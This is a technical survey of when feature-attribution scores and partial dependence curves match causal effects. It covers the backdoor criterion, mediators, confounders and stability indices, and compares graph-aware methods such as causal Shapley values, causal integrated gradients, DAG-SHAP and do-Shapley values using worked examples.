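No number of queries to the model can show what would happen to the real outcome. For that, the most useful link is a coincidence between two formulas, which Zhao and Hastie (2019) point out in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*. A partial dependence plot, a standard tool for displaying a model, shows the average prediction when one input has the value x and the other inputs, C, vary as they do in the data:

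PD(x) = E[f(x, C)]

This average is also the marginal value function for a single feature. It appears in Pearl's backdoor adjustment, a formula for computing the effect of an intervention from observational data.

The backdoor criterion states when the adjustment works. A backdoor path from X to Y is a path that begins with an arrow into X, whichever way its other arrows point. C satisfies the criterion if it contains no direct or indirect effects of X and blocks every backdoor path. C blocks a path if it contains the middle variable of a chain or fork on the path, or if the path has a collider and C contains neither that collider nor any of its effects.

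The derivation takes three steps. For any intervention, we can average over the values c of the other variables:

E[Y | do(x)] = Σ E[Y | do(x), c] · P(c | do(x))

First, C contains no effects of X, so setting X leaves its distribution alone, and P(c | do(x)) = P(c). Second, C blocks every backdoor path, so among cases with the same c, setting X to x gives the same expected outcome as observing it there, and E[Y | do(x), c] = E[Y | x, c]. Third, an accurate model computes f(x, c) = E[Y | x, c]. Substituting all three gives

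E[Y | do(x)] = Σ f(x, c) · P(c) = PD(x)

In graph B, the curve for X1 has C = {X2}. X2 is not an effect of X1, and it blocks the only backdoor path, X1 ← X2 → Y. The model is 2·x2, so the curve is flat, which matches X1's effect of zero. In graph A, X2 is an effect of X1, so the first step fails, and the curve is still flat even though X1 has an effect of 1.6. The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, since in graph B the curve for X2 has the correct slope of 2 even though the other input, X1, is an effect of X2.

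These results carry over to attributions when the model is additive, meaning that it is a sum of single-feature functions. IG is then the height of the partial dependence curve at the input minus its height at the baseline. The marginal Shapley value is the height at the input minus the curve's average height. If the backdoor criterion holds, both are real effects of moving X to its current value.

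When features interact, an attribution no longer predicts the effect of an intervention. Suppose Y = X1·X2 + noise, where the two features are independent with mean zero. The partial dependence curve for X1 is flat, and setting X1 to any value leaves the average of Y at zero. For an individual with x1 = x2 = 1, setting X1 to 0 would lower the expected outcome by 1. The marginal Shapley value of X1 at (1, 1) is ½, which matches neither the average effect nor the individual one. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots avoid this problem by drawing a separate curve for each row of the data instead of their average.

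### What has to be true

A partial dependence curve gives the total effect of X on Y under the following conditions:

1. The model is accurate, so that f(x, c) is close to the true average of Y for each combination of inputs.
2. The inputs include enough of the common causes of X and Y to block every backdoor path.
3. No input is an effect of Y.
4. No input is a mediator, a variable through which X affects Y.
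5. The intervention stays within the range of the data, including the combinations of x with the other inputs.

The second condition excludes hidden confounders. Zhao and Hastie's main example shows how hard these are to rule out. They trained three models to predict house prices in 506 areas around Boston from air pollution and other attributes. The models' predicted prices stayed roughly flat until pollution reached a certain level and then dropped. To interpret the drop causally, they assume that the other inputs block every backdoor path and that pollution affects none of them. The second assumption is doubtful because pollution could change who lives in an area, and one of the inputs is the percentage of lower-class residents. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal.

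Including an effect of Y as a feature can distort the scores of Y's causes. Suppose Y = 2·X + noise and Z = Y + noise, where the two noise terms have variance 1 and are independent of X and of each other. The best prediction of Y from X and Z is x + z/2. The curve for X has a slope of 1, half the true effect, because Z already reflects much of X's contribution.

A mediator can even change the sign. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, simulate parental income P, school funding F and graduates' salaries S:

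F = 2·P³ + noise

S = F − P² + noise

When P rises from 0 to 1 and funding responds, salaries rise by 2 − 1 = 1. With funding held fixed, they fall by 1. The partial dependence curve of an accurate model with both inputs therefore slopes downward, which correctly describes the direct effect but would mislead anyone planning to raise incomes. Loftus and colleagues use a causal model of the features to determine how F changes with P, and so obtain the total effect on the model's output.

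For direct effects, if the inputs include a mediator, they must also include any common causes of the mediator and Y. Otherwise, holding the mediator fixed can create collider bias between X and the hidden cause.

In the same simulation, Loftus and colleagues also trained a random forest, an average of many decision trees, and its direct curve for P rose where the true one fell. The noise in F has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so the data contain few cases in which income changes a lot while funding stays the same, and the forest probably had too few of them to separate the two effects. A model can predict well on ordinary data and still be wrong for the combinations of inputs that a partial dependence curve averages over.

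Even a correct total effect applies only while the rest of the system stays the same. Zhao and Hastie describe a model, trained on pneumonia patients, which learned that those with asthma were less likely to die. The hospital had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. Their risk really was lower under that policy, but a hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have removed the treatment that lowered it.

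### Choosing the inputs

As the examples with X2 missing showed, whether a score matches a total effect depends on which columns the model receives. For the partial dependence curve of X1, the slopes are:

| Inputs of the model | Best model | Slope for X1 | Total effect in graph A | Total effect in graph B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 and X2 | 2·x2 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| X1 only | 1.6·x1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |

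Leaving X2 out of the model gives the right answer in graph A, where X2 is a mediator, but the wrong one in graph B, where it is a confounder. The analyst cannot tell from the data which model to use.

Even when the graph is known, one model may not give every total effect. If graph A also has a direct arrow from X1 to Y, then Y = X1 + 2·X2 + noise. The model must now include X1 to get the effect of X2 right, because X1 is a common cause of X2 and Y. But it must leave out X2 to get the total effect of X1 right, because X2 is a mediator between X1 and Y. A model with both inputs has slopes (1, 2), while the total effects are (2.6, 2). An analyst who wants both total effects needs two models, or a method that uses the graph.

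### An early causal attribution method

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, were among the first to define attributions by intervention. They treat the network itself as an SCM, in which the inputs cause the output, and define the average causal effect of setting input i to α as

ACEᵢ(α) = E[output | do(xᵢ = α)] − baselineᵢ

The baseline is the average of the first term over the feature's range, with every value of α weighted equally. To save computation, the method approximates the first term from the network's second derivatives at the average input and fits a polynomial to the results. The method assumes that inputs may share hidden causes but do not cause one another, so the first term is a partial dependence curve. In graph A, the method gives X1 a score of zero.

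The scores from Chattopadhyay and colleagues' method do not satisfy completeness, which they consider unnecessary for causal effects. They criticise IG using the function y = a·b with the baseline (2, 2). For a = 3, IG gives a a score of about 3.5 when b = 5 and about 51 when b = 100. They call this misleading because a is the same in both cases. But lowering a from 3 to 2 reduces the output by 5 in the first case and by 100 in the second, so a score for an individual prediction should depend on b. Their method averages over b, so it describes a typical case.

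In one experiment, they trained a recurrent network on sequences whose class depended on the first three entries. For one sequence, their method gave these entries scores of 0.48, 0.72 and 0, while IG gave 0.51, 0.28 and 0.2. Replacing the third entry with noise changed none of a million predictions, so their method's score of 0 was correct. Replacing the first changed 1,956 predictions and replacing the second changed only 9, so by this measure IG ranked those two entries correctly and their method reversed them.

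*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* objects to this line of work more broadly, arguing that single pixels are poor units of explanation because people think about larger features, such as an object in the picture. But something unmeasured may influence both a larger feature and the prediction, so the guarantee that Janzing and colleagues obtained for the model's own inputs does not carry over to larger features.

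### Conditions and the effects they allow

| Quantity | Conditions | Effect it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A very small change in one input | Change in the model's output |
| Direct queries | Enough queries, and a limit on the model's steepness if the claim covers a whole range | Change in the model's output for the chosen intervention |
| IG | Additive model | Change in the output as the input moves from its baseline to its current value |
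| Marginal Shapley value | Additive model | Output at the input's current value, compared with the average over its usual values |
| IG or marginal Shapley value | Flexible model with curves or interactions | No single intervention in general, and possibly the wrong direction for a small change |
| Conditional Shapley value | Dependent features | No intervention in general; it describes what the feature values reveal about the output |
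| Partial dependence curve | Any model | Average output after setting one input |
| Partial dependence curve | All five conditions above | Total effect on the real outcome |
| Partial dependence curve | Mediators among the inputs, their common causes with Y also included, and the other four conditions | Direct effect on the real outcome, averaged over the other inputs |
| Partial dependence curve | A hidden confounder, or an effect of Y among the inputs | No effect on the real outcome in general |

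## Is a stable or useful explanation also a correct one?

An attribution that fails to predict interventions may still be stable, with scores that barely change when the model is retrained, or useful, for example in choosing which columns to keep. Stability and usefulness are easier to check than correctness because the checks don't require a known SCM. In *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, an earlier version of their paper on formalization, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) complain that evaluations often focus on such secondary qualities and leave out correctness.

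An explanation is stable if its scores change little when the input, the data or the model changes slightly. It is useful if its scores help with a particular task. It is correct if its scores equal a quantity specified in advance, such as each variable's total effect on Y.

### Each property without the others

An explainer that returns the scores (1, 1) for every input and every model is perfectly stable, but it doesn't help with any task, and its scores could be correct only by accident.

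An explanation can also be useful but unstable and incorrect. In graph B, let X2 be air pressure, X1 the reading of an imprecise barometer and Y the hours of sunshine, all relative to their averages. Suppose the data don't include a direct measurement of the pressure but have two identical columns of barometer readings. Training may then put the whole weight of 1.6 on either column. At a reading of 1, IG gives (1.6, 0) after one training run and (0, 1.6) after another. The scores are still useful for choosing which column to keep, since the one with the higher score explains 51% of the variance in sunshine by itself. But the correct total effects are (0, 0), because moving the barometer's needle by hand does not change the hours of sunshine.

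An explanation can be correct without being stable or useful. Suppose a model has one input and outputs 1 if the input is above zero and 0 otherwise, and the attribution score is defined as the change in output from a baseline input of −1. The correct score jumps from 0 to 1 as the input crosses zero, so it is unstable there. The score also always equals the model's output, so it is useless to anyone who has already seen that output.

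Sengupta and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a model's output jumps at some input, and the attribution scores must change at least in proportion to the output, then the scores cannot be stable at that input. A stable explanation of such a model would have to leave out the jump.

Experiments with people also do not establish that a useful explanation is correct. Researchers can measure whether users make better decisions when they see explanations, but Haufe and colleagues point out that users may adapt their judgment to incorrect explanations they saw earlier, which would reinforce wrong beliefs.

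### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta and colleagues measure stability with the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI). Let a(x) be the scores for an input x, let a′ be the scores after a small random change, and let d be a distance between two score vectors. The drift is the expected distance, and the index turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

Δ(x) = E[d(a(x), a′)]

ERI(x) = 1 / (1 + Δ(x))

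A drift of 0 gives an index of 1, a drift of 1 gives 0.5 and a drift of 4 gives 0.2. The index covers four kinds of change:

- **Input noise:** add a little Gaussian noise to the input.
- **Redundancy:** turn one feature into a near copy of another, then merge the two.
- **Model updates:** compare successive saved versions of a model during training, or models trained from different random seeds.
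- **Shifts in the data:** compare the average scores on two slightly different populations, or the scores at successive time steps.

Each kind of change has its own index, and time steps have a separate one. An analyst can average the indices or report the lowest. Reporting the lowest would expose a severe failure that an average might hide.

The value of the index depends on the units of the scores. At the input (1, 1) in graph A, IG's second score is 2·x2. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves it by 0.16 on average, so the index is 0.86. If we record Y in units a tenth of the size, every score is ten times larger and the index falls to 0.39. With cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the two vectors, the index is practically 1 in both cases. Sengupta and colleagues report that the ranking of methods hardly depends on the distance, with Spearman correlations of at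 least 0.92 across three choices, but a single value of the index is hard to interpret without the units and the distance.

The redundancy index can also penalise correct scores. For the duplicated temperature column with the model f = x1 + x2, IG at (1, 1) gives (1, 1). Sengupta and colleagues merge the columns by adding the second column's value to the first, which makes the merged input 2. They also delete the second score, which leaves 1. If the model keeps its weight of 1 on the merged input, IG gives it a score of 2. The drift is then 1 and the index 0.5, although IG's scores are correct both times. Adding the two original scores instead of deleting one would have given a drift of zero. Their own method, MCIR, gives both copies of a duplicated cause a score of 0 and has a perfect redundancy index.

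### The most stable explainers were the least useful

Sengupta and colleagues also ran a test that separates stability from usefulness. They compared gradient × input, which multiplies each feature's value by the model's gradient, with three simpler explainers. One returns constant scores, one returns the average attribution for every input, and one, judging by its name, uses only the label. They measured usefulness by R², the share of the target's variance that a linear model explains using the features an explainer ranks highest.

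| Explainer | Drift between time steps | Temporal index | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3.87 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Label only | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Average attribution | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Constant | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The constant explainer is enough to show that stability does not imply usefulness. Its exact R² matters less, because constant scores don't rank the features, so the result depends on how Sengupta and colleagues broke the ties, which they don't explain. A random choice would probably have kept some informative features.

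They conclude that reliability is "necessary but not sufficient" for a useful explanation. The table supports "not sufficient" but contradicts "necessary", at least for stability over time, because the least stable explainer, gradient × input, was the most useful. It was more stable under the other kinds of change, with indices of 0.88 for input noise and 0.85 for redundancy.

The low temporal index of gradient × input may not be a fault. For the model f = 2·x2, gradient × input gives X2 a score of 2·x2. If x2 goes from 1 to −1 between two time steps, the score has to go from 2 to −2, which is a distance of 4 and an index of 0.2, about what gradient × input got in the test. Sengupta and colleagues accept that scores should change abruptly when the underlying signal does, but their formula doesn't account for how much the input changed.

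### Does stability predict causal usefulness?

Despite this test, Sengupta and colleagues write that high reliability is "strongly predictive of causal usefulness in practice". Their evidence includes the linear SCM in which X1 and X2 cause Y and X3 is noise. There, the noise-stability index ranges from 0.99 for IG to 0.75 for random scores, and it ranks the seven methods in the same order as Mass, the undefined measure of how well they credited the causes. The indices for redundancy and model updates also give that order. The chance that two unrelated rankings of seven methods would match exactly is 1 in 5,040.

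The agreement depends heavily on which methods are in the list and which stability figures they get. Mutual information and HSIC have noise indices of 0.94 and 0.93 in this test, below IG. Elsewhere in the paper, Sengupta and colleagues describe both as almost perfectly stable by construction, since their scores do not depend on the input. The Spearman correlation between stability and Mass changes as follows, if the constant explainer ranks last on Mass:

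| Methods and figures | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Seven methods, as reported for the linear SCM | 1.00 |
| The same, with mutual information and HSIC perfectly stable | 0.45 |
| Seven methods as reported, plus the constant explainer | 0.33 |
| Both changes | 0.05 |

Even without the constant explainer, which arguably nobody would use in practice, there are only seven methods. One of them is random scores, and IG and DeepLIFT often give nearly the same answer. The test on electricity demand in Norway has a similar problem. There, features chosen by IG gave an R² of 0.72, against 0.42 for mutual information and 0.39 for HSIC. Sengupta and colleagues attribute the gap to the low reliability of mutual information and HSIC, although they treat both as perfectly stable on the same data in their main benchmark.

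Sampling error could also produce an association between stability and usefulness, because it makes scores estimated from random samples both less stable and less accurate. The index can detect this random error, but not an error that is the same every time. In graph A, for example, IG's score for X1 is 0 after every accurate training run and under any amount of input noise, although the total effect is 1.6.

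Image classification is a less artificial example than the constant explainer. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, IG had an index of 0.99 for both input noise and model updates. But its scores mainly highlighted edges, and the network's confidence did not fall steadily as Sengupta and colleagues removed the pixels that IG ranked highest. They therefore distinguish reliability from faithfulness to the model. However, Zhang and colleagues found that tests that alter the input are themselves unreliable.

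The term "causal usefulness" is part of the difficulty. A footnote defines it as "reflecting underlying causal structure and the effect of systematic variable interventions", and most people would call an explanation that does this correct. But a second footnote says that a higher index does not guarantee causal correctness. The two footnotes are compatible if "reflecting" means something weaker than equality. For example, IG's perfect ranking in the nonlinear SCM would help an analyst choose which variable to change first, even if the sizes of the scores were wrong. Causal usefulness in this weaker sense always depends on a purpose, and neither Mass nor R² is tied to one that involves intervening, so the barometer would do well on R².

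The main benchmark cannot settle the question because it is unclear what its numbers measure. Sengupta and colleagues label them as drift, where lower is better, but in the appendix they treat most of them as index values, where higher is better. For IG under input noise on brain recordings (EEG), the number is 0.9968. If that is drift, the index is only 0.50, but the appendix gives it as about 0.997. For IG over time on the same recordings, the number is 0.0236, which they do treat as drift in the main text, giving an index of 1/1.0236 = 0.977. One entry for SHAP is −0.2885, which cannot be a distance or an index value. It could be a cosine similarity, which is how they describe the measure for model updates in the appendix.

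The same numbers lead to opposite conclusions depending on how they are read. The main text reports widespread reliability failures in popular methods, especially under redundancy, while the appendix concludes that modern explainers are generally robust to noise and mild redundancy.

Stable explanations can still be useful. Sengupta and colleagues propose using the index to choose among saved versions of a model that predict about equally well. In their table of ten training runs on simulated electricity data, the index selected the version with the lowest validation loss six times. In the other four runs, it selected a version that they describe as nearly as accurate. Someone who monitors a system from month to month may reasonably prefer the version with more stable explanations, as long as nobody treats stability as evidence about causes.

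### What should the scores be correct about?

An explanation can be judged correct only against a stated quantity, and researchers disagree about where that quantity should come from. Haufe and colleagues think it should come from the user's problem. They object that the inventors of many methods started with an algorithm and never defined the right answer. They give the example of LIME, arguing that because nobody stated which features it should highlight, its output became the definition of importance and could not be wrong.

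They propose the opposite order, in which researchers first find out what a user needs to know, state it as a formal problem, and only then design a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on data with known answers. They call work on other qualities, such as robustness, premature until methods provably solve a defined problem. Different users would need different problem definitions. A loan applicant wants to know what would change the model's decision, whereas a doctor in intensive care wants to know what would change the patient's outcome, not just what would lower the predicted risk of death.

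Karimi (2026) argues in *Position* that the field already has a ground truth, the causal model of the system being explained, but has neglected to look for it. Karimi sorts requests for explanation into six questions. Two concern the data (what explains their distribution, and which factors generate them), two concern the model (how it turns inputs into outputs, and how its internal mechanisms work), and two concern a decision (why the model made it, and why it would have differed for another input). Karimi counts an answer as accurate and complete if it exactly matches what the true SCM implies.

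One of Karimi's theorems states that the true SCM is enough to answer all six, assuming no cycles and no hidden common causes. In graph A, for example, if we observe X1 = 1 and X2 = 1, we can calculate from the equations that the noise in X2 was 0.2. Had X1 been 0, X2 would have been 0.2 and Y would have been 1.6 lower.

The other theorem states that the true SCM is also necessary, because any other SCM answers at least one of the six questions wrongly. This adds little, since Karimi assumes that any two different SCMs disagree on at least one question. The theorem also applies only to someone who wants all six answers. For example, an analyst who confuses graph A with graph B will still be right that raising X2 by one raises Y by 2.

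Karimi calls the true SCM a "normative ideal" that, like the best possible classifier, researchers approximate but rarely have. He concedes that explanations based on correlation may be enough for spotting patterns, biases or anomalies. He also concedes that a perfect SCM of individual pixels would not help people until someone translated it into concepts they understand. Finally, he discusses the objection that some natural questions, such as what would have happened if an object had not been there, are hard to express in an SCM.

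A third position is that an explanation only has to be faithful to the model. Tests on hand-built networks in effect use this standard, and so do the common faithfulness metrics, which remove a high-scoring feature and check whether the model's performance drops. Haufe and colleagues object that these metrics give good scores to methods that credit suppressors. In graph C, for example, IG would pass by crediting the bowl's weight, which the model needs even though it is unrelated to the amount of flour.

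Karimi's position is closer to this one than it first appears, because he assigns questions about a model's workings to a separate SCM whose variables are the network's layers and outputs. The world's SCM does not determine the answers to these questions, since training on the same data can produce different models. Calling the causal model the ground truth therefore does not specify which causal model is meant, and in graph A the effect of X1 in the model's SCM differs from its effect in the world's SCM.

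Haufe and colleagues' demand to state the problem first is the most convincing of the three because it applies to any SCM. The example of min(x₁, x₂) showed that even when the SCM is fully known, a division of credit is neither correct nor incorrect until someone says what the shares should measure.

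## How do attribution methods use a causal graph when they are given one?

A graph-aware attribution method takes both the model and the causal graph of the features as input. It can therefore give different scores for graph A and graph B, even though both graphs generate the same data and lead to the same model, f = 2·x2. At the input (1, 1), the prediction is 2 and the average prediction is 0, so the scores for X1 and X2 must sum to 2 if the method satisfies completeness.

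In graph A, X2 has the value 1 because X1 contributed 0.8 and X2's own noise contributed 0.2. Since the model doubles X2, 1.6 of the prediction comes from X1 through X2, and 0.4 comes from X2 alone. The 1.6 could reasonably be credited to either feature or split between them. In graph B, X1 contributes nothing to X2, so the whole 2 belongs to X2. In their standard forms, the main graph-aware methods all give (0, 2) in graph B, which matches the total effects. Their results differ in graph A because they have different rules for assigning the 1.6.

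### Causal Shapley values

*Causal Shapley Values* keeps the average over all orders in which the features could arrive. It changes only the value of a set S of present features, which becomes E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. Graph A has four such values:

- With no features set, the expected prediction is 0.
- Setting X1 to 1 raises the expected value of X2 to 0.8 and the expected prediction to 1.6.
- Setting X2 to 1 gives a prediction of 2.
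- Setting both to 1 also gives 2.

If X1 is set first, it adds 1.6 and X2 adds the remaining 0.4. If X2 is set first, it adds 2 and X1 adds nothing. The averages are (0.8, 1.2), so the two features share the 1.6 equally. In graph B, setting X1 does not change X2, so X1 adds nothing in either order and the scores are (0, 2).

The method also splits each score into a direct and an indirect part. When a feature is added, the direct part is the change in the expected prediction while the features not yet added keep their distribution. The indirect part is the further change when that distribution shifts in response. In graph A, X1's 0.8 is entirely indirect and X2's 1.2 is entirely direct. The direct part of a score can differ from the feature's direct effect on Y. X2's direct effect is 2, but X2 adds only 0.4 when X1 is added before it, which lowers the average to 1.2.

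A bike rental example shows what the graph contributes. Let X1 be the season, X2 the temperature and Y the number of rentals, and compare a day with input (1, 1) to a day with input (−1, 1). The two days are equally warm, so the model predicts 2 and the marginal Shapley values are (0, 2) for both. The causal Shapley values are (0.8, 1.2) for the warm-season day and (−0.8, 2.8) for the cold-season day, whose temperature is unusual for the season.

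Because few analysts know the complete graph, the method accepts a partial causal order, in which features can be grouped without being ordered within their group. For each group, the analyst states whether the features are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. The software described in *shapr* (2025) requires the same information. If the features share a hidden common cause, setting one does not change the others in its group, whereas if they influence one another, setting a feature has the same effect as observing it.

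If all the features form a single group, causal Shapley values equal marginal ones when the features are assumed to share a hidden common cause, and conditional ones when they are assumed to influence each other. So anyone who reads marginal Shapley values as total effects implicitly assumes that no feature influences another.

### Asymmetric Shapley values

A year earlier, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, used causal knowledge to restrict the feature orders instead. Ordinary Shapley values satisfy an axiom called symmetry, under which two features get the same score if they add the same amount to every set of other features. Frye and colleagues object that symmetry can hide what an analyst knows. If one feature completely determines another, the two carry the same information and must share the credit equally, although the analyst might prefer to give it all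 to the cause.

They drop the axiom and give each order π its own weight w(π):

φᵢ = Σ w(π) · [ v(i and all features before it) − v(all features before i) ]

Completeness still holds because the weights add up to 1 and the contributions within each order add up to the whole difference. The distal approach gives equal weight to every order that places known causes before their effects, and zero weight to all other orders. In graph A, only the order X1, X2 remains, so X1 gets 1.6 and X2 gets 0.4. In graph B, only the order X2, X1 remains, so X1 gets 0 and X2 gets 2.

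Asymmetric Shapley values can be computed with only a little causal knowledge. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They required only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features, which leaves one in 495 of the possible orders. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model also uses.

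Asymmetric Shapley values average over the absent features conditional on the observed values of the others, with v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. This makes no difference in graph A, because observing X1 = 1 and setting X1 to 1 give the same distribution for X2. It matters if a hidden common cause produces the whole correlation between X1 and X2. Neither feature then precedes the other, so the method averages over both orders and the scores are (0.8, 1.2), although setting X1 would not change X2. Causal Shapley values are (0, 2) in that case.

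Frye and colleagues also describe a proximate approach, which puts effects before their causes and so favours immediate causes. In graph A it gives (0, 2), the same as IG. In graph B, however, X1 comes first, and observing X1 = 1 raises the expected prediction to 1.6. The scores are (1.6, 0.4), so X1 gets most of the credit even though it has no effect on Y.

*Causal Shapley Values* raises another objection to asymmetric Shapley values, which applies even when the graph is right. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent coin flips, X1 and X2, is 1. Its average output is ½, so when the output is 1, the flips share the remaining ½ and each gets ¼. Adding an arrow of strength zero from X1 to X2 changes neither the data nor the model, but the asymmetric scores change to (0, ½), because X1 must now be added first and knowing one flip alone does not change the expected output.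 Causal Shapley values stay at (¼, ¼).

### Causal integrated gradients

*Causal Integrated Gradients* builds the graph into IG. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features equal α, which runs from 0 to 1, and the model's output is 2α. Ordinary IG attributes all of the output to X2 because the model depends only on X2.

The causal version asks why X2 moves. It writes each feature as a function of its direct causes plus a remainder that depends on α. In graph A,

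x₂ = 0.8·x₁ + h(α), where h(α) = α − 0.8·α = 0.2·α

By the chain rule, the rate at which the output changes is then

2 · dx₂/dα = 2 · 0.8 · dx₁/dα + 2 · dh/dα = 1.6 + 0.4

Integrating from α = 0 to α = 1 doesn't change either term. The 1.6 is the indirect attribution of X1 through X2, and the 0.4 is the direct attribution of X2. In graph B, X2 has no causes among the features, so its remainder is its whole movement and its direct attribution is 2. X1 has a cause, but the model's gradient with respect to X1 is zero, so every term that passes through X1 is also zero.

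For several features, the score is

Rᵢ = ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ · ∂xᵢ/∂α dα + Σⱼ ∫ ∂f/∂xⱼ · ∂xⱼ/∂xᵢ · dxᵢ/dα dα

where j runs over the features that xᵢ affects directly. In the first integral, ∂xᵢ/∂α is the movement of xᵢ that its causes do not explain. In the second, dxᵢ/dα is its whole movement. The points at which the method evaluates the model are the same as in ordinary IG. Only the assignment of credit for the movement is different, so completeness carries over. If an arrow has a strength of zero, its indirect term is zero, and adding it does not change the scores.

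The formula follows indirect effects along only one arrow. Suppose graph A had an earlier variable X0, with X1 = 0.5·X0 + noise, and all three features moved from 0 to 1. X0's total effect on Y is 0.5 · 0.8 · 2 = 0.8, but its score is 0 because the model does not read X1, the only feature that X0 affects directly. The scores for (X0, X1, X2) are (0, 1.6, 0.4). A second version follows effects along two arrows and gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.4). The published implementation follows no more than two, so a cause gets no credit if its shortest path to any feature the model reads is three arrows long.

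In practice, the analyst supplies the graph's arrows, and a second model learns to predict each feature from its causes. The feature gets direct credit for the remainder, which is whatever this model cannot predict, including the influence of hidden common causes.

### Credit for arrows instead of variables

Some methods assign credit to the arrows of the graph. One is Shapley Flow, which Wang, Wiens and Lundberg proposed in 2021. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* describes it as crediting whole pathways from the sources of the graph to the output. Wherever we cut the graph between the sources and the output, the credits on the arrows that cross the cut add up to the whole change in the prediction.

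Suppose we draw the noise in X2 as a separate source in graph A. The arrow from X1 to X2 then carries 1.6, the arrow from the noise to X2 carries 0.4, and the arrow from X2 to the output carries 2. A cut just after the sources attributes 1.6 to X1 and 0.4 to X2's noise, as asymmetric Shapley values do. A cut just before the output attributes the full 2 to X2, as IG does. Both attributions come from the same flow, and the analyst chooses between them by choosing where to cut.

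*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* objects that Shapley Flow's scores violate completeness when summed over all features. In graph A, the scores on the three arrows do add up to 4, because the same credit passes along two arrows in a row. Reporting a single cut avoids this. The paper also objects that Shapley Flow allows only variables without incoming arrows to be sources of credit, so X2's own contribution of 0.4 would be lost. Drawing the noise as a separate source, as above, avoids this problem.

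The paper's own method, DAG-SHAP, intervenes on one arrow at a time. An intervention on the arrow from X1 to X2 makes X2 respond as if X1 had its current value, while X1's other effects stay the same. DAG-SHAP adds the arrows in every order that puts the arrows into a variable before the arrows out of it, and averages each arrow's contribution over these orders. A feature's score is the sum of these averages over its outgoing arrows. In graph A, the arrow from X1 to X2 always comes before the arrow from X2 to the output, so the first adds 1.6 and the second adds 0.4. The direct arrow from X1 to the output adds nothing because the model does not use X1. The scores are (1.6, 0.4) in graph A and (0, 2) in graph B.

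The case for working with arrows rests partly on an objection to causal Shapley values. In the order that starts with X2, this method sets X2 to 1 before X1 has its value, which the paper calls incoherent because X2 was 1 partly because of X1. The objection is wrong as a criticism of the intervention, since setting X2 from outside cuts it off from its causes, and the result, 2, is X2's correct total effect. The objection is stronger when the goal is to divide up what actually happened, because X1 supplied 0.8 of X2's value.

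The paper's worked example is less convincing. X1 is uniform between 0 and 1, X2 is X1 plus separate uniform noise, and Y is the larger of the two. For the input (1, 2), the causal Shapley values are (¾, 1¼) and DAG-SHAP's scores are (1½, ½). The paper argues that X1 should get more because it also affects Y through X2. But the calculation starts from an output of 0, as if everything began at 0, and then draws the noise at random once X1 has its value. If it starts from the average output, as the paper's definition requires, DAG-SHAP gives (½, ½). If the noise also starts at 0, DAG-SHAP gives (1, 1). X1 and X2 tie under either consistent baseline, although X1 still gets more than it does from causal Shapley values.

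DAG-SHAP improves on asymmetric Shapley values by letting X1's direct arrow come after X2's, so X1 can get credit for effects that need both features. This reduces the problem with the coin flips but does not remove it. With an arrow of zero strength from X1 to X2, three orders of the arrows remain, and X1's direct arrow comes last in only one of them. The scores are then (⅙, ⅓), compared with (¼, ¼) without the zero-strength arrow.

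### do-Shapley values and what they require

All the methods so far explain the model's output. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, instead explain the real outcome. Their do-Shapley values use

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

This gives the same scores as causal Shapley values, (0.8, 1.2) in graph A and (0, 2) in graph B, because the model predicts Y accurately and Y affects neither feature.

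Causal Shapley values and do-Shapley values differ when features are effects of Y. In graph C, where the total weight and the bowl's weight predict the amount of flour, the causal Shapley values are (1.5, 0.5). The do-Shapley values are (0, 0), because neither feature affects the amount of flour. Martin and Haufe found the same contrast in their diabetes example, where causal Shapley values wrongly give carbohydrate intake a negative score. The do-Shapley values in graph C sum to 0 even though the prediction is 2 above average, because they satisfy completeness for the effect of setting all the features rather than for the prediction.

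Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are the only scores with four properties:

- The scores add up to the effect of setting all the features.
- A feature gets zero if setting it never changes the distribution of Y, whatever else has been set.
- Two features get the same score if setting one always has the same consequences as setting the other.
- For any set of features, the sum of the scores approximates the effect of setting that set, in the sense of least squares.

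These values describe the world, so computing them from observational data takes more than a model. For every set S, the effect of setting S must be identifiable. Without hidden common causes this always holds, and the formula is

E[Y | do(x_S)] = Σ E[Y | x] · ∏ P(xᵢ | earlier variables)

where the sum runs over the values of the variables outside S, and the product has one factor for each of those variables. For S = {X1} in graph A, we average 2·x2 over the distribution of X2 given X1 = 1, which gives 1.6. For S = {X2}, the average runs over X1, which the prediction ignores, and the result is 2.

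Jung and colleagues give a sufficient condition for identifying do-Shapley values from observational data when there are hidden common causes. No variable may be linked to one of its own direct effects by a hidden common cause, or by a chain of such links through other variables. Suppose a hidden variable affects both X1 and X2 in graph A, and the arrow from X1 to X2 has an unknown strength a. Setting X1 to 1 then changes the expected value of Y by 2a, and the do-Shapley values are (a, 2 − a). The data don't determine a, because the hidden variable could account for any part of the correlation between X1 and X2. The data do determine X2's total effect, which is still 2, but not its do-Shapley value, which depends on how much credit X1 gets.

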